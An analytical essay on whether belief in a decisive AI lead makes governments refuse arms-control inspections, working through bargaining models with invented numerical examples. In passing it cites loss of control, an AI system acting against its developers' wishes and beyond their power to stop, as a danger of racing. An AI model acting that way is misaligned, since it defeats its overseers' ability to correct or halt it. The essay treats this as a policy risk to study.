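# How leaders' beliefs about decisive AI advantage shape their willingness to accept verification

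## Decisive advantage, verification, and how one could affect the other

Some political leaders, officials and AI developers believe that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a lead that its rivals can never reverse. An agreement to limit or slow such AI would need a way to check that each side complies, and the checks would probably reveal to foreigners some of what governments and companies now keep secret. Does the belief in an irreversible lead make governments refuse such checks? If so, what could change their minds?

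In September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. They announced no inspections, and neither Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) nor ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) mentions any way for one country to check what the other is building. Each government chooses what to tell the other through an incident channel, whereas an inspector may see things the host did not choose to show.

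The announcements cannot establish that belief in a decisive AI lead was the reason inspections were not up for negotiation. They record what two governments said, which may differ from what their political leaders believe, and they do not show how much either side would have lost from an inspection.

### An ordinary lead and a decisive one

A decisive advantage is a lead in power large enough that its holder can impose its terms on rivals and keep the lead. The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a LessWrong post by Mateusz, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Bostrom defined it as the holder having technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a later definition that emphasizes duration, in which the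 holder can indefinitely secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power.

Most leads fall far short of a decisive advantage. Mateusz points out that the United States was much more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but still failed to install or preserve the governments it wanted. A decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival is even harder to achieve. Patell and Guest note that the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike below the level it finds unacceptable, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. A lead can also be short. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead is decisive only if something happens during those seven months that the state that is behind cannot later undo.

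Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make a decisive advantage possible, but the perception that it will may be enough to affect how governments behave. The winner-take-all belief is that the first state to reach a certain capability gains a decisive advantage and the others lose for good. A government can refuse or accept inspectors because of this belief, whether or not it is true.

### Watching a rival with and without its help

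Verification means checking whether a party is keeping an agreement, and it seldom gives certainty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification tools as ways to give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

Suppose two neighbouring restaurants agree to close on Mondays. Each owner can check by walking past the other's door. This is unilateral monitoring, which means watching a rival without its help. States do it with satellites, spies and intercepted communications. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls an agreement that relies only on such monitoring a closed deal.

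Now suppose that the owners also agree to stop using frozen fish. Nobody can check this from the street, so each has to let the other into the kitchen. This is cooperative monitoring, which the watched party must permit. Between states, it takes the form of inspections, overflights or data declarations. An agreement that uses it is an open deal. But a visitor who comes to check the freezer also sees the recipes and the suppliers' invoices. Similarly, access that proves a state's compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off.

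Verifying limits on AI would probably require inspections inside data centres. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that data centres and their power supplies are visible, which makes unilateral monitoring easier. But the same cluster of chips may run permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and satellite images do not show which.

### Why the belief could lead a state to refuse

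The winner-take-all belief could reduce a government's willingness in four ways, and they do not all affect the same states.

A government that expects first place in AI to bring lasting dominance has a reason to avoid any agreement that would keep it from getting there, though it might still sign a weak one. Patell and Guest describe an aggressive state that feigns restraint until it holds the advantage, then breaks its promise because the gains far outweigh the damage to its reputation. Effective inspectors would threaten that plan. Expecting lasting dominance therefore raises a state's temptation to cheat, meaning what it expects to gain by secretly breaking an agreement, after accounting for the drawbacks and the risk of detection.

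Writing about the Cold War, Coe and Vaynman argue that even believers in nuclear superiority should want to achieve it at the lowest possible cost, so the belief alone need not rule out an agreement that saves both sides money. The argument looks weaker when leaders expect the advantage to end the competition, because a rival would then have to offer something worth as much as permanent dominance, and few governments would do that.

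The belief also makes a rival's cheating seem more dangerous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, considers a case in which breaking the rules at scale for even a short time could bring a decisive advantage before anyone else could respond. If key states thought this plausible, the study concludes, agreements that rest on verification alone would become "unstable and dangerous". It adds that if monitors can check compliance almost in real time, a cheater would have to gain the advantage extremely quickly, perhaps within hours, which narrows the problem considerably.

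A government that fears cheating will demand more inspection of its rival, and because rivals usually insist on reciprocity, it would have to allow more inspection at home. It may agree to that, or it may decide that no inspection would detect cheating quickly enough and refuse to join an agreement at all. An observer who sees only the refusal could mistake a government that wanted stronger verification for one that wanted none.

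Belief in a decisive advantage also makes secrets more valuable, and so makes inspection riskier. Daley writes that a monitor confirming that a training run stayed under an agreed limit might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training workload, and could learn from them how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process. In an ordinary commercial race, a laboratory would lose some of its lead from such a leak. To a government that thinks a few months will settle the world's balance of power, the same leak could mean losing everything. Daley adds that the inspected state must also consider what a rival could infer later, when better AI systems analyse the stored data.

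Finally, the state ahead in AI may expect to win without a deal. Daley argues that if a large lead in AI confers a durable first-mover advantage, advance warning of training runs weakens that advantage, so the leading state has no incentive to take part in monitoring, while the state behind may welcome it. This effect depends on a government's confidence in its own position as well as on how much it thinks a lead is worth, so two governments that agree about what AI will do could still disagree about inspectors because one of them thinks it is winning.

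### Why the belief could lead a state to accept

The belief that AI could give one side a decisive advantage also frightens whichever side expects to come second. If that side expects to be permanently subordinate, it should value almost any arrangement that slows its rival or at least shows what the rival is doing. A side that is ahead but doubts its lead will last has a similar motive. Daley considers a limited exchange of warnings most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will become durable.

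Fear of losing can also lead governments to responses other than inspections. Patell and Guest's main concern is that a government which expects a rival to use AI to threaten its survival may attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, or may develop its own systems more recklessly to keep up. A government that is behind and afraid may also want to inspect its rival's laboratories far more than it wants to open its own.

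The other fear concerns what winning would involve. Mateusz lists three dangers of a race for decisive AI: loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it; a first strike by a side that is not sure enough of winning, even if it thinks it probably will; and a concentration of power in the winning country that undermines the values it raced to protect. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap*, a report Mateusz draws on, that these dangers follow from the same assumptions that make racing look attractive. If a system is powerful enough to subdue a nuclear state, its makers might fail to control it, and that state might go to war to prevent its development.

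A comfortable lead eases a government's fear of coming second, but does little to ease a fear of losing control of AI, since the leading state is the closest to building the dangerous system. The fear of losing control is therefore more likely to persuade a state confident in its lead to accept inspectors, if anything can.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues from the history of arms control that extreme, shared risks can motivate even rival powers to cooperate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* claims that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency because they strongly believed in the danger, and that they might otherwise have rejected these inspections as expensive or as an intrusion on sovereignty. However, the treaty requires inspections of the states that gave up nuclear weapons, while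 the five recognised nuclear powers have no matching obligation. The example therefore shows that fear can lead states to admit inspectors, but not whether it can do so when a state thinks it is about to gain a decisive advantage.

### Other reasons to keep inspectors out

Governments refused inspectors long before anyone worried about decisive AI, often for reasons that had little to do with how much they stood to gain from winning. Anyone who claims that the winner-take-all belief causes refusal has to show that it explains refusal better than those reasons do.

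One reason governments refuse inspections is to hide weakness. Coe and Vaynman show that Britain opposed inspections of its forces between the world wars because the Admiralty feared that visitors would discover stocks of war material at "a dangerously low level". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. This reason for refusing doesn't depend on a belief in a decisive weapon. A government today could likewise turn inspectors away because its chips sit idle or its models are worse than it has let on.

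Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in the 1990s mainly because the United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and inspections of his palaces and of the office in charge of his personal security would have helped that effort. Almost all the obstructed visits involved such sites. This pattern suggests a way to test whether a government is resisting inspections to protect its regime or to protect an AI lead. In the first case, it should resist most at sites where the regime is exposed, and in the second, at the laboratories and data centres where the lead resides.

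Domestic politics can block a deal that negotiators would accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, reads both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty was tolerable, with no technical basis for either. Opponents of an agreement can always describe one more way to cheat and demand one more inspection. Coe and Vaynman think that the domestic-politics explanation depends on the trade-off between access and security. In their view, the hawks on one side are hard to satisfy because the other side cannot safely grant the access they ask for.

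The remaining possibility is that hostile governments refuse each other's inspectors out of distrust, whatever the technology. Distrust surely matters, but it cannot explain everything. A review of past arms control in War on the Rocks found that rivals could reach agreements in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

The best evidence that a winner-take-all belief affects a government's willingness to accept verification would come from a government whose view of the stakes changed while its weaknesses, domestic opponents and distrust of the rival stayed roughly the same, but such cases are rare.

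### Inferring beliefs from words and actions

Leaders' refusal to accept verification is a poor guide to what they believe. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it was hiding weapons work, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The officials' mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

Leaders' public statements are weak evidence of what they believe, because they are also moves in a negotiation. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent may well believe this, but he would have reason to say it anyway, to lower Chinese hopes of concessions or to reassure voters who are wary of China. Taken literally, his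 statement describes an ordinary lead that is worth having for protection against cyberattacks, which is a weaker claim than that the winner takes all.

A willingness to negotiate is just as ambiguous. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that states also negotiate to gain an advantage, although scholars and commentators often treat arms control talks as a sign that states have turned cooperative. A state that trails in AI may propose limits because it fears the technology, or only because it wants the leader to slow down.

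Historians and political scientists therefore give more weight to private records and to choices that required some sacrifice. Officials judge their adversaries in the same way. Katagiri and Min (2019), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. They found that material actions shaped the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than Soviet statements did, and that private statements were a more precise channel than public ones. The study did not assess whether the White House's view was correct.

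Leaders' public speeches are still some evidence of what they believe. *Public and private beliefs of political leaders* (Dyson and Raleigh, 2014) compared Saddam Hussein's speeches with his private remarks. According to PsyPost's account of the study, the two were usually similar, although he spoke of the United States with more hostility in public and more nuance in private. Speeches are probably a better guide to a leader's general outlook than to the inspection terms he would ultimately accept, which a negotiator has good reason to hide.

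The winner-take-all belief makes sacrifices less reliable as evidence of a state's intentions. A sacrifice reveals intentions only if a state with worse intentions would refuse to make it. Patell and Guest point out that when the expected prize is enormous, an aggressive state may willingly make a large sacrifice now to look restrained until it is ready. Even a sincere sacrifice shows a rival only the intentions of the government that makes it, and a later government with far more power may have different ones.

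## What bargaining theory says about high stakes and inspection

A government that cannot judge its rival's intentions can still make an agreement if it would catch cheating early enough to make the cheating pointless. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of when inspection can catch cheating that early. In their model, a decisive weapon does not by itself make a deal impossible. A deal fails when inspectors learn too much that their own government could exploit. It also fails when the weapon could be ready before the other side can respond, a case they exclude by assumption.

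Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) sets out a puzzle about why wars happen. War wastes lives and money, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. The same puzzle applies to arming, which is also wasteful. Two states could agree now to whatever terms an arms race would eventually force on them and save the cost of the race, yet they rarely do.

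### The players and their choices

The model has two states. The arming state (B) could build a new weapon, and the monitor (A) wants to prevent this. In each period, they bargain over disputed issues worth 1 in total. Both value each period at δ times the one before, where δ is slightly below 1, so the issues are worth 1/(1−δ) over all time.

In each period the monitor either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers a division of the issues. "Conflict" covers anything costly the monitor does to protect its relative power, including an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, or its own arms build-up. After an offer, the arming state decides whether to open itself to cooperative monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If the state accepts, it then decides in secret whether to invest in the weapon. The investment costs k and succeeds within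 the period with probability λ. Success becomes public at once because a newly armed state wants its rival to know.

If the state invested and failed, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the state is open ($\tau_o$) than when it is closed ($\tau_c$). The monitor can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms would make deals harder to sustain.

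The values W are what each side expects to get from a conflict. They depend on whether the arming state was closed (c), open (o) or newly armed (n) when the conflict began. Conflict always destroys something, so the two sides' values add up to less than the total. An invented example makes the results easier to follow:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight on the next period compared with this one | 0.98, so the total value is 50 |
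| k | Cost of trying to arm for one period | 0.05 |
| λ | Chance that the attempt succeeds in that period | 0.1 |
| $\tau_c$ | Chance of detection without cooperation | 0 |
| $W_c^A$ | Monitor's value from conflict | 24 |
| $W_c^B$ | Arming state's value from conflict | 20 |
| $W_n^B$ | Arming state's value once it has the weapon | 35, 40 or 48 |

Without a deal, the arming state stays closed to inspection and invests in the weapon, and the monitor either tolerates this or starts a conflict. In the example, it starts a conflict. If the weapon is worth 40, the arming state can expect about 33 from peacefully working towards it, and the monitor will not settle for less than 24. Those add up to more than the 50 available, so no peaceful outcome satisfies both. Conflict leaves them with 24 and 20, and 6 is lost. The losses from any deal must fit within that 6, which is called the surplus.

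Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the arming state in their model stays closed because openness would help the monitor in a conflict. It is not trying to hide its weapons work, since everyone in the model knows that a state without a deal is arming. A refusal to admit inspectors therefore does not prove that a state has a secret programme, and American officials were mistaken to treat it as proof in the case of Iraq.

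### Deals that rely on spying

In a deal, the arming state gives up the weapon and the monitor offers it a better share of the disputed issues. If the monitor catches it cheating, both go back to what they would have done without a deal. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 gives the condition for a closed deal, which relies on unilateral monitoring alone:

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,(W_n^B-V_p^B)$$

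Here S is the surplus and $V_p^B$ is what the arming state gets after it is punished (20 in the example). The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the most the state can lose by cheating. The state loses its reward if the attempt succeeds, because that ends the deal, or if the attempt fails and the monitor notices.

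The condition is easier to read if k is small enough to ignore. It then becomes:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)} \;\le\; \frac{S}{W_n^B-V_p^B}$$

The left-hand side is now the probability that a state which keeps cheating gets the weapon before the monitor catches it. Suppose the weapon is worth 40. Keeping the deal is worth at most 26 to the arming state, which is the 20 it would get from conflict plus the whole surplus of 6. Cheating yields 40 if the state gets the weapon and 20 if the monitor catches it first. That beats a certain 26 only if the probability of getting the weapon is above 30 per cent, so monitoring has to keep the probability below that level.

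Without detection, a patient cheater always succeeds eventually, so the example has no closed deal. With the small cost k restored, a deal becomes possible once the detection probability reaches about 0.25 per period. This threshold falls to about 0.16 if the weapon is worth only 35 and rises to about 0.40 if it is worth 48. Higher stakes therefore require modestly better detection. Even if the weapon won its owner nearly everything, close to the full 50, the threshold would be below 0.44.

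Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of detection the transparency requirement. It is higher for a state already skilled in the technology, since a covert effort would probably succeed sooner. It is also higher for a ban on nuclear weapons than for a limit of a hundred, because the first few weapons change the balance of power most. Spying can meet the requirement more easily for warships, which are large and distinctive, than for cyber weapons of similar power.

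### If inspectors learned only about compliance

When spying is not enough, the arming state can open itself to inspection. Suppose inspectors learn whether it is complying and nothing else of military use. The condition for a deal is then the same as before, with $\tau_o$ in place of $\tau_c$, and cooperation can raise $\tau_o$ as high as the two sides need, in the extreme case by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Without leakage, a deal is therefore always possible, and the monitoring never has to be perfect (Corollary 2).

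If monitoring is perfect, an arms agreement can hold however decisive the weapon is, even if the monitor's response would be slow and ineffective. A state that cheats is no better off than it would have been without an agreement, because in either case the monitor knows immediately that it has started to arm and responds just as slowly. So neither side loses any military advantage by agreeing, and both save the cost of the race.

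In the model, a rival can get a state to give up the race by offering much less than the value of permanent dominance, although the winner-take-all belief seemed to imply that the offer would have to match it. A rival that monitors the state only has to offer more than the state could expect to get by trying to arm under inspection. In the example, a share worth at most 26 is enough to make a state give up a weapon worth 40, or even 48, because under inspection it would probably fail to get the weapon.

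Earlier theorists had linked war to hidden arming. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) show that when everyone can see a decision to invest in arms, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. When investment can go undetected, a state may try to present its rival with a finished weapon, so the rival may strike without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. But a state could usually choose to let others see what it is doing, and Coe and Vaynman explain why it often does not.

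### When inspection gives something away

Openness usually does help the monitor in a conflict. Inspectors may recruit sources or note where to aim, and overflights may show that an army is weaker than it looked. Proposition 3 adds a second condition to cover this. An open deal has to meet the earlier condition, adjusted for the possibility that the monitor attacks while the other side is still open, and it also has to satisfy:

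$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta\,[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

$V_c^B$ is what the arming state gets if there is no deal, which is 20 in the example. The inequality compares what each side could get by openly walking away from a deal. When the weapon is worth 40, the arming state can get about 22 by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm, which leaves at most about 28 of the 50 for the monitor. The monitor can walk away by using its inspectors' findings to win a conflict. Conflict was worth 24 to the monitor before the inspections began, so if they raise that value by more than about 4, no division of the 50 will keep both sides in the deal.

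Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. It sets the maximum level of openness, while the transparency requirement sets the minimum. An open deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. The transparency–security trade-off is the tension between these two requirements.

Suppose that a detection probability of τ moves g × τ of conflict value from the arming state to the monitor, so that g measures the leakage from inspections. With the weapon worth 40 and g at 5, any detection probability between about 0.28 and 0.81 supports a deal. The minimum is slightly higher than the earlier 0.25 because the monitor must now receive more, which leaves less to reward compliance. With g at 20, the monitor needs at least 0.40 to be sure of compliance, but the arming state cannot safely allow more than 0.20, so there is no deal. A deal is possible only when g is below about 12.5.

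Repeating the calculation for the other two weapons shows that high stakes do more harm when inspections leak:

| Value of the weapon | Detection needed with no leakage | Range that works when g = 5 | Highest g that allows a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.16 | 0.17 to 0.91 | 18.8 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.28 to 0.81 | 12.5 |
| 48 | 0.40 | 0.44 to 0.65 | 7.1 |

A more valuable weapon raises the minimum, because it increases the temptation to cheat, and lowers the maximum, because it makes expelling the inspectors and racing more attractive. A deal over the most valuable of the three weapons can survive less than half as much leakage as a deal over the least valuable. The winner-take-all belief may also raise g by making secrets more valuable. High stakes could therefore block an agreement mainly through leakage.

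If the monitor could credibly promise never to use what it learned, the arming state could allow inspection and both would avoid the losses of conflict. But nobody can hold the monitor to that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides want an agreement that at least one of them would later have a reason to break.

How severe the trade-off is depends on what the agreement limits and who is inspected. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in nuclear bombs, mainly requires access to a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. A ban on turning that material into bombs would cover small, quick work that could be done at many military bases, where inspectors would also see much that the ban doesn't cover. Katzke and Futerman make the same distinction in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), following work by Vaynman and Volpe.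 Inspectors need more access when a technology's banned and permitted uses are hard to tell apart, and they are more likely to learn secrets when the technology is closely integrated with a state's other activities. A country whose press already reports on its army and economy has less to lose from inspection than one that conceals both.

States can try to reduce leakage without reducing detection, as the superpowers did in the 1980s when they redesigned the inspections for a missile treaty. They can also have a third party inspect and report only whether the state is complying, which in principle reduces g to zero. Both governments would then have to trust the third party to report any cheating it found and to keep their rivals' spies off its teams.

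### How fast the weapon could arrive

Corollary 2 depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short, so that λ and k are small and the monitor can react before much arming has happened. In the appendix proofs, they treat k and λ as "arbitrarily small", which makes the temptation to cheat in any single period as small as the proof requires.

Even perfect monitoring gives a cheater one attempt, because the monitor can respond only after the period ends. In the example, where the weapon is worth 40, that attempt is worth making if λ, the chance of winning, is above about 0.30. No agreement can then hold, even if detection is certain and the inspectors leak nothing. The threshold is about 0.40 for a weapon worth 35 and about 0.22 for one worth 48.

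The same rule appears in Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, which is about bargaining between states whose relative power is changing. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be what the two states could secure by fighting, and let B be the total value they are dividing (here B is a quantity and does not refer to the arming state). Bargaining breaks down if

$$\delta M_1(t+1)-M_1(t) \;>\; B-[M_1(t)+M_2(t)]$$

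Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. State 2 would need a large concession to accept its rival growing stronger, and state 1 cannot credibly promise one because it will have no reason to honor the promise once it is strong. In the example, arming raises the arming state's position by 20, so the expected shift in one period is 20λ. This exceeds the surplus of 6 from not fighting once λ passes about 0.30.

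Fearon had described the problem a decade earlier in the case of preventive war. A declining state may attack even if it does not expect its rival to attack later, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk a general war partly because they feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would not have been credible, because Russia would have had no reason to keep it once it was stronger.

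The expected shift is λ multiplied by the gain, so the size of the change matters as well as its speed. If having the weapon is worth only about 6 more than conflict without it, even certain and immediate success does not rule out a deal. The gain also cannot exceed everything at stake. In the example, a weapon worth almost the full 50 would still leave room for a deal at any λ up to about 0.20. A belief that AI will bring enormous power is therefore compatible with leak-free inspection if the power builds up over many periods, but may not be if it could arrive in one jump, between one opportunity to respond and the next. This makes belief in sudden breakthroughs a more serious obstacle to verification than belief in enormous power.

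Powell gives another reason to distinguish jumps from gradual change. In a model of Fearon's, two states bargain over territory that is a source of military strength. If each concession shifts power only slightly, they never fight, because they keep adjusting the terms. But if conceding one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, would make power jump, a state may fight rather than give it up, since its rival could use the new strength to demand more. When both states are patient enough, even a small jump can have this effect.

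What counts as fast depends on how long a rival takes to react. If a secret project has a 5 per cent chance of success each month, a rival that can act within a month faces a λ of 0.05, and in the example a monthly detection probability of about 0.11 would be enough for a deal. A rival that needs eight months to interpret the evidence, agree on a response and begin it faces a λ of about 0.34, and no monitoring would be good enough for a deal. The response has to begin before the weapon is ready, but it can take a long time to work, because the conflict values already allow for that. Even the near-real-time checks discussed earlier would lose much of their value if governments then spent months deciding what to do.

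These limits become stricter when both sides can arm, as the United States and China can with AI. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case and find that their main results hold, but that the same surplus must now outweigh both sides' temptation to arm. If each side could gain 20 from arming and conflict is still worth 24 and 20, each side's monitoring must detect arming with a probability of about 0.61, up from 0.25. The highest λ at which perfect, leak-free monitoring works falls from 0.30 to about 0.15.

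The surplus can also change. If both sides thought a conflict would destroy 12 instead of 6, with the loss split equally between them, the required detection in the one-sided example would fall from 0.25 to about 0.10, and the limit on λ would rise to about 0.52. In the model, a more dangerous race therefore gives the two sides more to save. Katzke and Futerman are pessimistic about arms control for AI in general but more hopeful about controls on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because racing to build it endangers the racers themselves.

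The surplus shrinks if one side is too weak to contest the race. Suppose the arming state is so strong that conflict would be worth 35 to it and only 9 to the monitor, and the weapon would raise the arming state's figure to 48. The monitor then does slightly better by tolerating the arming than by fighting. A deal would save only the cost of arming, about 0.4, which is too little to sustain a deal at the example's reaction speed, however much monitoring there is. This supports Daley's claim that a state confident in its lead has little reason to accept monitoring, although the obstacle is the rival's inability to respond, not the size of the prize. If the monitor could react ten times as fast, a deal would be possible again.

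### Leaders who disagree about the stakes

Coe and Vaynman assume that the only secret is whether the arming state is investing. Both states know everything else in the model, including how valuable the weapon would be, how likely it is to work and how a conflict would turn out. This is a strong assumption for AI, where officials in the same government disagree about whether a decisive advantage is possible.

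A mistaken belief about how much a rival values the weapon could prevent a deal or lead to an inadequate one. Suppose the weapon is worth 35 to the arming state and g is 10. Any detection probability between about 0.19 and 0.46 would then support a deal. If the monitor wrongly believes that its rival values the weapon at 48, it will conclude that it needs a detection probability of at least 0.49 and that its rival will tolerate no more than 0.33, so it will see no point in negotiating. If the monitor instead believes that its rival values the weapon at 35 when the rival values it at 48, it may accept inspections too weak to deter cheating. A government's willingness to accept verification therefore depends partly on its beliefs about what its rival believes.

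Political leaders may also disagree about who would win. Suppose the monitor thinks a conflict is worth 28 to it and the arming state thinks it is worth 24. Together they expect 52 from a conflict that can yield at most 50, so no division of the issues would satisfy them both. Fearon describes such a disagreement before the war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia saw no need for serious concessions, and Japan went to war. Two governments that each expect to win the race to advanced AI would have the same problem, even if they agreed about what winning was worth.

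Uncertainty about how power will shift can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift and has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars under this assumption, but less often than in standard models. A government that is unsure whether AI will transform the balance of power may therefore be less inclined to act drastically than one that is convinced it will. This gives some reason to expect doubt about a decisive advantage to help negotiations, though the paper is about war, not inspections.

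More openness would correct some of these mistakes, but it involves the same trade-off. Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew its own army far better than the Russians did. If Japan had been able to share this knowledge, Russia might have offered better terms. But the Russians had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances of winning.

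## Four beliefs about an AI lead and what each implies for verification

Two governments could both accept the bargaining model and still disagree about AI inspections because they expect different things from an AI lead. Researchers and AI developers have defended four broad positions. Some think a lead would be decisive and the right country could hold it safely. A second group agrees that it would be decisive but thinks racing for it is too dangerous. A third also agrees, but expects rivals to sabotage the leading project before it succeeds. A fourth doubts that any AI lead would be decisive. Officials within one government may hold different positions.

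### A decisive lead that the right country could hold safely

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He fears that an authoritarian government would use superintelligence to conquer other countries and gain total control at home.

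The best argument for racing is about safety as well as power. If democratic and authoritarian developers are nearly tied when AI starts to improve very quickly, each will be too afraid of the other to take precautions. A developer with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to be careful. Every month of lead therefore makes the most dangerous period a little safer, provided the leader does slow down when it matters.

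Others took similar positions in 2024. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calling for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

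A leader that accepts this argument has strong reasons to refuse inspectors, because a leak would take away its safety margin as well as its advantage. Aschenbrenner also thinks a safety treaty is unrealistic. He argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would realise that falling months behind could mean falling behind forever, and could too easily break out of the agreement. The laggard should want to inspect the leader, but it has little to offer in return and may steal the technology instead.

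Katzke and Futerman object that the safety margin probably can't exist. They argue that a state that races for a decisive advantage runs a serious risk of war unless its rivals have not noticed what superintelligence would do, it can hide its project, or its rivals think they might win. But rivals that have not noticed are not racing, so there is no need to race them. Hiding the project would mean concealing huge data centres and their power supplies. And if rivals think they might win, the race is close and nobody has a safety margin. Better security against theft does not solve the problem, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to attack.

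Advocates of racing could reply that rivals may be too unsure to go to war. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The United States could strengthen the last doubt with what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible to use AI that way. The rival would need a way to confirm that the guarantee was real. So even a government determined to stay ahead might accept some inspection, although inspectors would check how it could use its AI rather than whether it was building it.

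### A decisive lead that is too dangerous to race for

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman base their case against racing on the claim that a decisive lead would have to arrive suddenly. To overpower every other military, including those with advanced AI, a system would have to improve so fast that nobody could catch up or intervene. Such a jump would also leave its developers very little time to learn to control it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a leader could instead pull away gradually, but they think this is less likely because rivals would see it coming and the technology would spread.

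They describe the race as a game in which two states each choose whether to race or hold back. The table gives the payoffs to one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

When only one state races, the paper's table doesn't make clear which state gets 2 and which gets 0, but the argument works only if the racer gets 2. A state then does best by copying its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10 and racing only 2, because racing alone still risks war and loss of control. If the rival races, racing is slightly better than being left behind. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

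Suppose a state believes that its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. In general, a state should hold back if

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

where a is what it loses by holding back when its rival races (1 in the table), and b is what it gains by holding back when its rival does the same (8 in the table). Verification helps by raising p. Katzke and Futerman conclude that it could be far from perfect and still be good enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race.

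That conclusion is sensitive to the two outcomes in which only one state races, and the winner-take-all belief affects both. Changing those payoffs while keeping the 10 and the 1 gives very different requirements:

| Value of racing alone | Value of holding back alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |
| 9 | −20 | 95% |
| 12 | 0 | No level is enough |

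A political leader who expects the loser to be permanently subjugated may sincerely prefer that nobody race and still demand very strong verification. If a leader values winning alone more than mutual restraint, as in the last row, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Confidence in the rival's restraint then doesn't help, because it only makes cheating look easier. Inspections would have to catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. Verification can therefore end a race by reassurance alone only if each side prefers that nobody race over winning.

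Optimism about controlling AI makes a government much harder to reassure, as another example in the paper shows. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that China is 20 per cent likely to build it if the United States does not. If Washington considers losing control and Chinese dominance equally bad, building looks safer. Inspections that cut its estimate for China from 20 per cent to 5 would reverse the decision. But if Washington thought the risk of losing control was only 1 per cent, inspections would have to cut that estimate to below 1 per cent.

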